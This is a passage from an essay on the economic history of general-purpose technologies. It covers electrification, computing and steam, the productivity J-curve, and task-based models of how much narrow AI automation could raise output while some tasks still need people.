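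The design of machine tools was a third obstacle. In 1901 toolmakers generally did not build tools that could connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their products, and one engineer was calling for a "complete re-design" of machine tools for motors alone. A 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend. Toolmakers had little reason to redesign their products while few factories had unit drive, and unit drive brought smaller gains while tools were designed for belts, which is the deadlock Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe. Power companies sometimes broke it. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation free of charge.

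Only part of the forty-year delay was a failure to invest. Waiting for a factory to wear out can be sensible, and rebuilding everything around the motors of 1890 would have been foolish because they were expensive and hard to supply with power. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's argument applies to the part of the delay that a well-coordinated group of firms would have avoided. The engineers' accounts show that this part existed, but not how long it was.

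### How much of the 1920s surge came from electricity?

David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries from 1909–19 to 1919–29. The exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the first of those decades. An increase this broad suggests a common cause, and the spread of electric motors is an obvious candidate.

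To measure the effect of unit drive, they compared industries to see whether productivity growth rose most in those that adopted it most widely. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) used their estimate in growth accounts like those Crafts made for steam. The estimate implies that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in manufacturing in the 1920s. That growth had risen from 0.5 per cent a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3 per cent, so unit drive would account for half of the increase.

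Manufacturing was about 30 per cent of the American economy, so the same effect comes to about 0.7 percentage points a year for the whole economy. Including this effect, electricity contributed 0.98 points a year to American growth in the 1920s. Ordinary growth accounting would give only about 0.3, because it leaves out what users gain by rearranging their factories. Crafts puts electricity's contribution from 1899 to 1929 at 0.56 points a year.

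The comparison between industries does not prove that motors caused the surge, because industries that adopted unit drive quickly may also have been changing in other ways. American manufacturing as a whole was changing too. Henry Ford's engineers had perfected the moving assembly line just before the First World War and shared their methods freely. Mass immigration from Europe stopped in 1914 and did not resume, and after 1920 the hourly pay of industrial workers was 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer. David and Wright consider a purely technological explanation inadequate and attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and the new labour market.

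Britain is a useful comparison because its economy did badly in the 1920s for reasons unrelated to electric motors. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6 per cent a year in 1873–1913 and by 1.9 per cent in 1924–37, and capital per unit of output fell in every branch of manufacturing. Growth was faster after 1929, when engineers built most of the national grid, than in the five years before. By the late 1930s British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Electrification therefore seems to have raised productivity in a very different setting, but by much less than in the United States. David and Wright suggest that schooling is part of the reason. American employers could hire from a growing number of high-school graduates who learned new routines easily, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining without a comparable replacement.

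### Solow's paradox

Soon after Solow's joke, the American economist Paul David compared computers to electric dynamos. He wrote that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos were everywhere "but in the economic statistics". David (1989) also warned that the analogy would have many limitations if taken very literally.

Economists have since measured how much computers were contributing to productivity growth when Solow made his remark. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve produced the best-known estimates for American business outside farming. Crafts combined their figures for computers, software and communications equipment, and the totals are shown here in percentage points of annual labour productivity growth.

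| Period | More computing equipment per worker | Higher productivity in making the equipment | Total from computing | Growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| 1991–95 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 1.54 |
| 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.79 | 2.43 |

Computing supplied half of the growth in labour productivity in 1974–90. Solow was still right that national productivity looked poor, because all other sources together added only 0.68 percentage points a year. Computing's contribution doubled between 1991–95 and 1996–2001, and this increase accounts for all of the acceleration in labour productivity growth in the late 1990s.

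Computers' earlier contribution to growth was small because they were still a small part of the economy. Income from computing equipment was about 3.3 per cent of national income in 1974–90, so the amount of equipment per worker could grow by 12 per cent a year and still add only 0.4 percentage points to growth. Computers supplied at most 1.5 per cent of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979, and around 14 per cent in 1990. David and Wright judge that the economy of the late 1980s was about as computerised as American manufacturing was electrified at the start of the twentieth century.

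Crafts concludes that the paradox came mostly from unrealistic expectations, and that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much so early. The contributions in the table compound to a gain in output per hour of about 30 per cent by 2001. Steam engines and railways took 150 years to raise British output per worker by about 23 per cent, or 29 per cent with steamships included.

Part of the difference comes from better statistics. American statisticians count a faster computer as a larger quantity of computer, and nobody has made a similar adjustment for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little less than 0.2 points a year to computing's contribution. Without it, computing's contribution would be well above steam's and about equal to electricity's in 1899–1929. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) found that electricity spread more widely,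 while information technology improved more and kept falling steeply in price.

The fastest phase did not last. American productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, after about a decade.

### Reorganising the office

The figures in the table leave out the gains firms made by changing how they worked, just as ordinary accounts leave out the rearranged factory. An IMF (2025) article compares three such changes: steam meant moving workers into factories, electrification meant redesigning production lines, and information technology meant reshaping firms' administration.

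The personal computer made this harder in one respect. David and Wright point out that manufacturers succeeded by selling a machine that could handle almost any kind of information and leaving each buyer to adapt it to particular tasks. In their view, the same generality that helped computers spread also created much of the work of adapting them. They argue that designers could have tied the machines more closely to specific jobs, which would have affected the productivity of the people doing those jobs more directly.

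The best evidence that adaptation mattered comes from individual companies. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) studied 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Measured by changes over a single year, computers added about as much to output as expected from any other investment of the same cost. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. The most likely reason is that firms spent those years retraining people, changing their procedures and buying different software. Alternatively, the firms that bought many computers may have been improving for other reasons. Simply being better run from the start would not explain the pattern, though, because the study compares changes within each firm.

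Studies of whole industries were less encouraging. Kevin Stiroh found no clear effect of computer investment on total factor productivity growth in data for 1974–91. One company can gain by taking customers from another, which adds nothing to the industry's output. Many of the heaviest computer users were also in services such as finance, where output is hard to measure.

Estimates of gains across the economy have changed substantially with revisions to the data. Crafts reported in 2001 that total factor productivity growth outside the computer-making industries had jumped from about 0.5 per cent a year in 1974–95 to 1.1 per cent in 1996–2000, and many economists took part of this rise as a sign that reorganisation was raising productivity. In the revised figures he used two years later, the rate for 1996–2001 was 0.47 per cent, hardly higher than before. Computers clearly helped some firms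 to reorganise profitably, but the national figures do not show a burst like the one in American factories in the 1920s.

### The productivity J-curve

Some of the benefit may be missing from productivity figures because statisticians do not record all the investment behind it. When a company buys a computer, the national accounts count the purchase as investment, which is part of output. When its staff spend a year working out new procedures, the accounts usually record their wages but not the procedures, so the company seems to have used a lot of labour to produce nothing.

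In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson write that a general-purpose technology needs "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments" before it reaches its potential (quoted by Wladawsky-Berger). Measured productivity is too low while firms make these investments. It is too high later, when the investments yield extra goods, because the statistics count the goods but not the intangible assets that helped produce them. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

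Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For three years, five of them stop making goods and redesign how the others work. Each worker-year of redesign adds 0.2 units of goods in every later year.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Goods produced (measured output) | Goods plus the value of the redesign work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
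| 1 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 96 | 101 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 97 | 102 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 103 | 103 |

Measured labour productivity falls by 5 per cent in year 1 and jumps by more than 6 per cent in year 4, so a newspaper might well report first that the new technology had failed and later that it had worked a miracle. The last column, which counts the redesign work at cost, never falls and never rises by more than one unit a year. The only technical progress in this economy is the redesign that people have already paid for, but growth accounts that leave it out would show total factor productivity falling sharply and then surging.

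The two errors partly offset each other when firms keep investing at a steady rate, so the J-curve matters most when spending on a new technology is rising or falling quickly. After adjusting for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that American total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent higher by the end of 2017 than official figures showed. They infer the size of this hidden investment largely from the stock market. If investors value a company at much more than its buildings and equipment cost, the company probably owns something valuable that its accounts leave out, such as well-designed procedures. But investors can be wrong, and a high share price can also reflect a monopoly.

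The J-curve can also serve as an excuse. A company that spends heavily on a technology with no future will have low measured productivity for a while too, so you cannot tell from early productivity figures alone whether an investment is useful or a waste of money. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain a disappointing result should have other evidence that the investment is working, such as faster or better work inside the firms that started earliest.

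### Has the concept become too loose?

Some economic historians doubt that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw proposed candidates including water wheels, steam, electricity, railways, motor vehicles, lasers and the internet, along with forms of organisation such as mass production. David and Wright, who use the concept themselves, worried that it "may be getting out of hand", because history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

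Alexander Field went further in *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008). He and other critics object that scholars apply the label loosely and in hindsight. An economist writing in 1960 could reasonably have applied it to nuclear power. Economists study electricity's slow start because they know it later succeeded, but they rarely study the slow starts of technologies that never became important. A long delay followed by a surge can therefore look like a law when it is partly a result of studying mostly successes.

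Even electricity has failed one test of whether it was a general purpose technology. In *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?*, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2004) examined how widely later patents cited earlier inventions and found that electrical patents had a narrower influence than those in some other fields, including chemicals. But patents are an imperfect guide, because many of the gains from motors came from moving lathes and rebuilding workshops, which didn't require a patent.

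Defenders of the concept of a general-purpose technology reply that critics expect too much of it. Early models predicted that productivity would slump and then boom, but the definition used by Bekar and colleagues requires neither because it leaves productivity out. A definition can also be useful when borderline cases are uncertain, and economists can still agree that steam and electricity qualify. David and Wright respond to the complaint that the list of such technologies is too long by ranking the candidates. They treat the assembly line and automatic materials handling as subordinate to electrification rather than as separate revolutions.

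The reply preserves the definition, but the label is then of little use in forecasting. David and Wright see a similar limit in the parallel between dynamos and computers. Given the dynamo's history, it was reasonable not to be disappointed with computers by 1990, but that history could not guarantee that a productivity surge would come or show when.

Engineers' reports, comparisons between industries and the British experience all suggest that factories adopting electric motors gained much more from redesign than from cheaper power. Forecasters can look for similar redesign around a new technology without deciding what to call it. For electricity, an early sign was that lathe makers had redesigned part of their range around motors by 1904, at least fifteen years before the surge in national productivity.

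## What did people supply that the machines could not?

The people who worked with steam engines, electric motors and computers supplied the versatility and independence of a general agent, which the machines lacked. They chose what to use the machines for, fitted them to each workplace, dealt with whatever went wrong, organised other people's work around them and invented improvements. Economists have measured some of this work, mostly by looking at which workers employers wanted after the machines arrived.

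### Fitting steam engines to their sites

The first steam engines pumped water out of mines. Textile and metal producers used them increasingly from the 1740s, and large breweries and paper mills also had them by 1800. For each new use, someone had to see that an engine might be profitable and work out how to connect it. Craftsmen also had to build the machinery and keep it running. *The Wheels of Change* (2022), a study of the skilled mechanics known as wrights, argues that such technical competence mattered much more than schooling or literacy in the early stages of industrialisation.

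It is hard to show that steam engines raised the demand for skill, because places with many good craftsmen may simply have bought more engines. *Human Capital Formation During the First Industrial Revolution* (de Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf, 2019) uses geology to get around this problem. It compares 42 English counties, which had 2,207 steam engines in total by 1800. It measures skill by the occupations of more than 2.6 million men, which Anglican clergy recorded at baptisms between 1813 and 1820. A standard scheme sorts such occupations into four levels: unskilled (such as labourers), lower-skilled (weavers), medium-skilled (carpenters) and highly skilled (engineers).

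Engines burned coal, and coal lies near rock that formed about 300 million years ago. Counties with more of this rock had many more engines per person, but the researchers found no significant link between the rock and schools, apprenticeships or population density around 1700. They therefore estimated the effect of engines on workers' skills using only the differences in engine numbers that the rock predicts. On this estimate, going from no engines to the West Riding of Yorkshire's level (0.44 per 1,000 people) would have cut the unskilled share of male workers by 13 percentage points, from an average of 42 per cent. Counties with more engines also had larger shares of engineers, wrights and machine makers.

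The same increase in engines would have reduced the number of primary schools per person by 64 per cent, and it widened the gap in literacy between men and women. Men probably learned the new skills at work.

The geological method has weaknesses. A study of only 42 counties could easily have missed a moderate difference in 1700. Cheap coal also encouraged industries that needed heat, such as iron-making, so the effect may come from coal-based industry in general. De Pleijt and her co-authors themselves treat engines as an indicator of wider technological change. The skill scheme also gives a weaver the same grade whether he wove fine cloth at home or minded a loom in a factory.

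That last weakness matters because many historians think early factories reduced the need for skill by replacing craftsmen with machine-minders. De Pleijt and colleagues suggest that workers typically moved into factories from unskilled farm work. Both could be true of different people at different times, since the baptism records end in 1820, before the power loom had displaced most hand weavers.

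### Minding the looms

The power loom took over the basic motions of weaving. It raised and lowered the threads, threw the shuttle between them and wound up the cloth. The weaver replaced the shuttle when its yarn ran out, tied broken threads and freed stuck shuttles. Damp, heat and poor yarn made breaks and jams more likely.

A loom made cloth only while it was running, so output depended on how well the weaver did this remaining work. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, notes that a new weaver might keep a loom running only 20 per cent of the time. Novices worked slowly, caused faults and noticed others too late.

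The economist Bessen studied the payroll records of a weaving room with 144 looms in Lowell, Massachusetts. During a depression in 1842, the mill gave each weaver three looms instead of two. The weavers could not keep up, so the mill ran the looms about 15 per cent slower. After about a year and a half, the looms were back at their old speed and each produced about as much as before. Between 1835 and 1855, output per weaver per hour rose from about 7 yards of cloth to about 13, a gain of 2.9 per cent a year, on largely the same looms. Bessen estimates that inventions and other technical changes accounted for at most 0.3 percentage points of this gain, and the ordinary substitution of machines for labour as wages rose for about 0.1. He attributes the rest to what weavers learned on the job.

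Some historians think the weavers produced more because the mill made them work harder. Bessen replies that they had the strongest reason to work harder in the summer of 1842, before the mill cut the rate it paid per yard, but their output did not clearly rise until early 1844. This is good evidence that they needed time to learn, but learning may not explain the whole gain. Bessen estimates the effect of learning by subtracting the other causes from the total, so his estimate would include any extra effort he failed to detect.

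The mill lost about 10,500 yards of cloth while training a new weaver on three looms, compared with about 2,800 yards on two. By 1842 training weavers on three looms had become worthwhile, because cloth was cheaper relative to wages and weavers were staying longer. In an earlier article on the same mills, *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, Bessen (2003) found that literate weavers learned the new technology faster, but local residents, some of them illiterate, stayed longer.

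The Lowell records cover only two decades in which few important new devices came into use. Inventions contributed more over the whole nineteenth century, and Bessen estimates that learning accounted for a third to a half of technical progress in weaving. A weaver in 1902 produced more than 25 times as much comparable cloth per hour as a hand weaver in 1802.

Many of the inventions dealt with faults that weavers had been fixing by hand. For example, the weft fork stopped the loom when the yarn broke or ran out, so the weaver no longer had to wind it back. One was patented in Britain in 1834, but American mills did not use it widely until the 1870s. By 1900 inventors had worked on every task in weaving except cleaning and removing the finished cloth. Weavers remained at least as important. In *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, Bessen finds that mechanisation eliminated some tasks and their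 skills, but raised the return to skill in the tasks that remained. A weaver with seven looms had to notice a fault quickly and decide which loom to attend to.

### Computers and skilled staff

Firms that used computers heavily wanted more skilled workers. The main evidence is *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1999), which tested whether computers, new ways of organising work and skilled workers are complements, meaning that each is worth more to a firm that has the others. If they are, firms should tend to adopt them together, and firms that combine them should produce more than the sum of their separate contributions.

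Both tests supported the idea. Firms that used computers more tended to give ordinary workers broader jobs, make more decisions at lower levels and have more self-managing teams. Firms with more computers, and firms organised in this way, also tended to have more skilled workers. The managers surveyed believed that computers had increased the skill and independence their workers needed. In the later version of the study, Bresnahan and colleagues reported that computers had a larger effect on the demand for labour in firms that had also reorganised.

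A likely reason is that computers made information easier to get, while people still had to judge what it meant and act on it. The study does not prove this, because well-managed firms may buy computers, reorganise and hire skilled people for other reasons, and comparing firms cannot fully rule this out.

Skilled people also carried knowledge from one firm to another. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how electricity changed armed forces, argues that engineering professions store what people learn about a general-purpose technology and spread it between industries. Electrical engineering and computer science both developed this way. In one of the study's examples, the Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russia had far fewer engineers and electrical firms than Britain and could not take full advantage of electricity. Russia was also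 poorer than Britain in many other ways, so the case illustrates the argument but is a weak test of it.

### Displacement and reinstatement

Machines took work away from some people and created it for others. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo separate these effects in a model that treats production as a list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call displacement. New technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, at least at first, which they call reinstatement. The third effect is that higher productivity makes production cheaper, which raises output and therefore the demand for workers in the tasks they still do.

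In a simple version, every task takes an equal share of spending, so

total wages = output × share of tasks that people do

Suppose there are 100 tasks and people do 60 of them. Machines then take over 12 of those 60, and output rises by 10 per cent. Later, 12 new tasks for people replace 12 old ones that machines did.

| | Share of tasks people do | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | 100 | 60 |
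| After automation | 48% | 110 | 52.8 |
| After new tasks appear | 60% | 110 | 66 |

Without the new tasks, output would have had to rise by 25 per cent to keep total wages at 60. Workers do worst when a machine is only slightly cheaper than they are, since it displaces as many of them as a much cheaper machine would but adds little to output. The assumption that each task keeps the same share of spending often fails when machines make some tasks very cheap.

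Cash machines are a small example of both effects. Wladawsky-Berger writes that they took over most routine cash handling, while a wider range of bank staff began to advise customers on loans, mortgages and investments.

The best evidence on the larger scale comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which traces new job titles in the United States from 1940 to 2018 and links them to census records. About 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. This is strong evidence against the idea that machines steadily reduce the kinds of work left for people. The figure probably overstates how much of the work was new, because a new title can describe an old job or a narrower part of one. The investment firm Apollo's chart of the finding, *60% of today's workers are employed in occupations that didn't exist in 1940* (2024), goes further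 than the study by calling the new titles "occupations".

New work did not appear automatically. Autor and his co-authors used patents to distinguish innovations that help people in an occupation do more from innovations that do their tasks for them. The first kind raised demand for workers in the occupation, and the second lowered it. To check that the innovations caused these changes, they used the effects of breakthroughs from two decades earlier. They also found that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly over the past four decades than before, while the boost from helpful innovations has not grown.

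The new work also did not always go to the people who had lost the old work. In the early industrial revolution, several hundred thousand skilled and well-paid hand weavers lost their trade within a few decades. According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), a smaller number of power-loom workers replaced them, for lower wages and in dangerous conditions. Many of those who eventually gained were their children or grandchildren.

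### Workers and horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that new machines might do to human workers what tractors had done to farm horses, first reducing their role and then almost ending it. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960.

Horses mainly supplied pulling power, and once engines supplied it more cheaply, nobody found enough other work that horses did better. People could learn other jobs. A ploughman could learn to drive the tractor, and his daughter could become a typist or a telephone operator. This explains why the same engines nearly eliminated working horses but left people in demand.

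The horse's decline came late, however. Railways ended long-distance coaching, but they brought far more goods and passengers to the stations, and horses carried most of them from there. Britain had more horses at the end of the nineteenth century than at the beginning. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, the railway displaced horses from some tasks and reinstated them in others, until motor vehicles could make the short journeys too. Someone in 1900 who predicted demand for horses from the previous seventy years of steam would have been badly wrong. Likewise, two centuries of new jobs for people don't guarantee that more will follow.

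Leontief's comparison of workers with horses has other weaknesses. When a horse's work was worth less than its feed, its owner could sell it for slaughter and stop breeding replacements. People own the machines, vote, and can tax or share the income from the machines, so even a collapse in the demand for labour need not end as it did for horses. People also sometimes want a person to do a job, such as nursing or teaching, even if a machine could do it.

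As a claim about wages, though, it would hold if machines could take up new tasks as quickly as people can. Earlier machines could not, partly because automation used to need precise step-by-step instructions, whereas modern AI can learn from examples (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues at Google, *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity*, 2024). A middle-aged hand weaver with one trade and nowhere else to work was already closer to the horse's position than to the typist's.

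### Without an artificial general agent

"Transformation without a general agent" can mean two different things. The first is that no artificial system has general abilities, and people keep supplying the judgement that machines lack. The industrial revolution is a clear precedent for this. The second is that a collection of narrow machines transforms the economy with hardly any people involved. Steam, electricity and computing offer no precedent for that, because nobody ever ran a cotton mill, an electrified factory or a computerised bank that way.

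Narrow AI can therefore have a very large effect without doing everything itself, as long as people are available to do the rest. But the supply of people is slow to increase. The Lowell mill could buy another loom whenever it wanted one, but because it could not copy an experienced weaver, it had to train each new one from the start, giving up thousands of yards of cloth in the process.

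## How much can narrow automation add while some tasks still need people?

Economists usually study automation with a model in which output depends on many different tasks. In that model, output would double if machines did 30 to 50 per cent of the economy's work at no cost and the people they replaced moved to the remaining work. A tenfold rise would require machines to do 70 to 90 per cent. Tasks that still need people and improve slowly limit how much progress elsewhere can add. Published estimates for AI range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to growth without limit, mostly because economists disagree about how many tasks machines will take over and how soon.

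### Why free work is worth less than it seems

Suppose an insurance company has 100 people handling claims, half reading documents and half visiting damaged houses. Software then takes over the reading at no cost. If the 50 readers learn to inspect houses, the company can handle twice as many claims. If they can't, it can handle only as many as before, because every claim still needs a visit. The company saves 50 salaries, but the economy gains nothing until those 50 people produce something else.

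Most companies can, to some extent, use more of the cheap task and less of the scarce one. The insurer might settle small claims from photographs and send people only to the badly damaged houses. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a company can make this switch, with zero meaning it can't switch at all. At 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task could make up for a shortage of any other, so a single free task would make output infinite. That absurd result is one reason to think the elasticity for a whole economy is below 1.

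The economist Charles Jones first applied this idea to poverty. *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2007) argues that the richest countries are more than 50 times as rich as the poorest partly because a problem at any stage of production reduces the value of the work at all the others. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the idea to computing. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they had in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

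Jones uses radiology as his example of a single job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are more radiologists now than in 2016, and that they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

### The formula

The standard way to write output (Y) as a combination of tasks is

Y = (a₁X₁^r + a₂X₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

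Each X is the amount of one task, each a is that task's importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so a task that becomes very abundant adds a term close to zero, and the scarce tasks determine the total.

Let s be the share of all costs that goes on the tasks about to become free. Under competition, each term in the brackets makes up the same fraction of the total as that task's share of costs. If we choose units so that output starts at 1, the terms for the soon-to-be-free tasks add up to s and the rest add up to 1 − s. Once the free tasks are available without limit, their terms vanish and only 1 − s is left in the brackets. Output rises by the factor

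(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

This assumes that nobody changes jobs. If people did all the work to begin with, a fraction s of them are now free, and spreading them over the remaining tasks gives each of those tasks 1/(1 − s) times as many workers. Output rises by that factor as well, so the whole gain is

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The second formula is optimistic because it assumes that people are equally good at every task, that they move to new work immediately, and that the machines cost nothing to build or run. It simplifies to 1/(1 − s) when σ is close to zero, as in the insurance company, where freeing half the work doubled the number of claims. The first formula also becomes 1/(1 − s) when σ is 0.5, so when a writer uses that expression, it is worth checking whether the displaced workers have found new jobs.

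Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, and Jones concludes that infinite software would make the country only 2 per cent richer. With σ at 0.3, the formulas give a gain of 0.9 per cent if software workers stay idle and 2.9 per cent if they move to other work. With σ at 0.5, the gains are 2 and 4 per cent respectively. The gain is small in all four cases because software's share of GDP is small. But the 2 per cent covers only the software industry, and many programmers work for banks, retailers and manufacturers. Counting them would raise the share, s, and the gain.

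The table shows what share of pre-automation costs must be freed for larger gains, assuming that displaced workers move to other work.

| Elasticity of substitution | Share of work to free for output to double | Share to free for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 44% |

British output per worker rose to about 2.8 times its 1760 level by 1910. With σ at 0.3, machines would have to do about half of all work at no cost to produce a gain of that size. The Maddison Project, a widely used set of long-run estimates, shows world output per person rising about fifteenfold since the early nineteenth century, which would require machines to do about 85 per cent of the work. DeLong's figures show a rise of more than thirtyfold, which would require about 91 per cent. Many narrow AI systems could reach these shares together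 if each took over a few per cent.

Each further step of automation also adds more output as the remaining work shrinks. With σ at 0.3, automating the first tenth of an economy's work raises output by 16 per cent, but going from 80 to 90 per cent multiplies it by 2.7. So growth may change little for a long time and then speed up, and an economy that stops after automating half its work misses most of the possible gain.

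### Where the displaced workers go

A larger example shows how much the gain depends on the displaced workers. About two-thirds of American GDP goes to labour. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) suppose that AI takes over half of that work, namely every task a person could do remotely at a computer. They calculate that infinite productivity in this third of the economy would raise GDP by only 18 per cent if σ is 0.3.

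But they hold everything else constant, so the former office workers produce nothing. If those workers joined the half of the workforce that does physical and personal work, while the amount of equipment stayed the same, the same model would give a gain of about 48 per cent. If investors then added equipment until it earned its old rate of return, output would reach about 2.7 times its starting level. The formula gives this result when s is one-half, because office tasks account for half of all wages and equipment is no longer scarce.

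Moving half the workforce would take many years, and many workers would not be good at the new jobs, as when an accountant retrains as an electrician. The 18 per cent figure is probably more accurate for the first few years. Over a generation it is likely to be much too low, because young people can train for different jobs.

### How low is the elasticity?

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They draw on many studies of how easily firms swap equipment for labour, which almost always find values below 1. One meta-analysis they cite has a mean of 0.3, and newer studies estimate between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for σ because firms in the data could also give new tasks to machines, which makes swapping look easier than it is when the division of tasks is fixed.

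They also point to computing equipment's share of income in American business, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3 per cent, even though the quantity of computing has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other things, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share would have grown. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't show how far below. With a σ of 0.3, a thousandfold fall in the price of computing would cut its share of income by more than 99 per cent if computers kept doing the same tasks. The actual share fell by less than a third, because firms kept finding new uses for computers.

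The elasticity may also be higher over long periods. A company that can't do without letters this year can switch to email within ten years. If σ were 0.75, automating all the office tasks would multiply GDP by 3.4 even if the displaced workers stayed idle, compared with 1.18 if σ were 0.3. The existing estimates make 0.75 unlikely, but none of them comes from an economy in which a third of the work has become almost free.

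### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also used the model to measure how much automation contributed to American growth. In their version, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. If the machine gets cheaper relative to the worker by 3.6 per cent a year, it will do the task for about half the worker's cost twenty years later.

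Their equation for total factor productivity is

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at the same tasks and anything else unrelated to machines. For American private business in 1950–2023, the figures in per cent a year are 1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, where −0.1 is the baseline and 0.35 × 3.6 is the machine term. Nearly all the growth comes from the machine term. The baseline looks surprisingly low, but it leaves out education, which statisticians count separately. Jones and Tonetti guess that a graduate today, without a computer, would probably not be much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

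They then imagine that firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 per cent, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. The economy would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth.

The percentage depends on what counts as automation. If only the moment when a task switches from people to machines counts, automation contributed nothing, as Jones and Tonetti say. If firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1987 instead of 1950, the loss would be 57 per cent in car making, 50 per cent in software and retail, and 20 per cent in computers. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as fast after firms stopped giving them new tasks, which is doubtful.

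If the 87 per cent figure is roughly right, narrow machines produced most of modern American productivity growth without a general agent. But that growth was only 1.2 per cent a year, and to achieve it firms had to automate about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year for seven decades.

### The weak step in the measurement

The rate of 1.7 per cent comes from estimates by ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti used instead of hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry. For each industry, they asked it to list about 100 tasks that were essential both in 1950 and today and that people could in principle do. They then asked it what fraction of each task machines did at ten-year intervals, and took a simple average. By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000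 and 81 per cent in 2023.

Nobody has yet checked these answers against an independent count. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. The published instructions for car making tell the chatbot to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, presumably because somebody copied them from the agriculture version. The January draft of the paper called the measure the key "weak link" in the results.

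The list also leaves out work that did not exist in 1950, even though Autor and his co-authors found that most American workers now have job titles introduced after 1940. Jones and Tonetti treat new work as a new way of doing old tasks, so a tractor with satellite navigation is another way to till the soil. This is reasonable for farming but less convincing for video games. They also tried a version of the model in which new products need new tasks, and report that many of its predictions were the same.

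Their results barely change if σ is a little lower, but they depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. With σ at 0.1, the loss from stopping automation in 1950 is still 57 per cent. With σ at 0.5 it is 134 per cent, so productivity would have fallen. But if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and the baseline could explain 1.1 of the 1.2 points, so automation might have contributed very little.

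The figures have also changed between drafts. In January, Jones and Tonetti found that stopping automation would have removed essentially all productivity growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at "around half". The 87 per cent figure is from March. Different definitions may explain some of the variation, but I would treat any share between a half and nearly all as compatible with their evidence.

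### Two possible futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which the economy's output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They ran it with two sets of numbers. In the first, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth in output per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and the model's income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

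Infinite income is unrealistic, because the model has no limits on energy, land or materials. The result still shows that growth could speed up sharply, but only if machines eventually take over every essential task. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth in both cases eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. On the historical pattern, the paths with and without those permanent human tasks look the same for about 75 years, so for decades no one could tell from growth figures which path an economy was on.

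Whether growth explodes depends roughly on this ratio:

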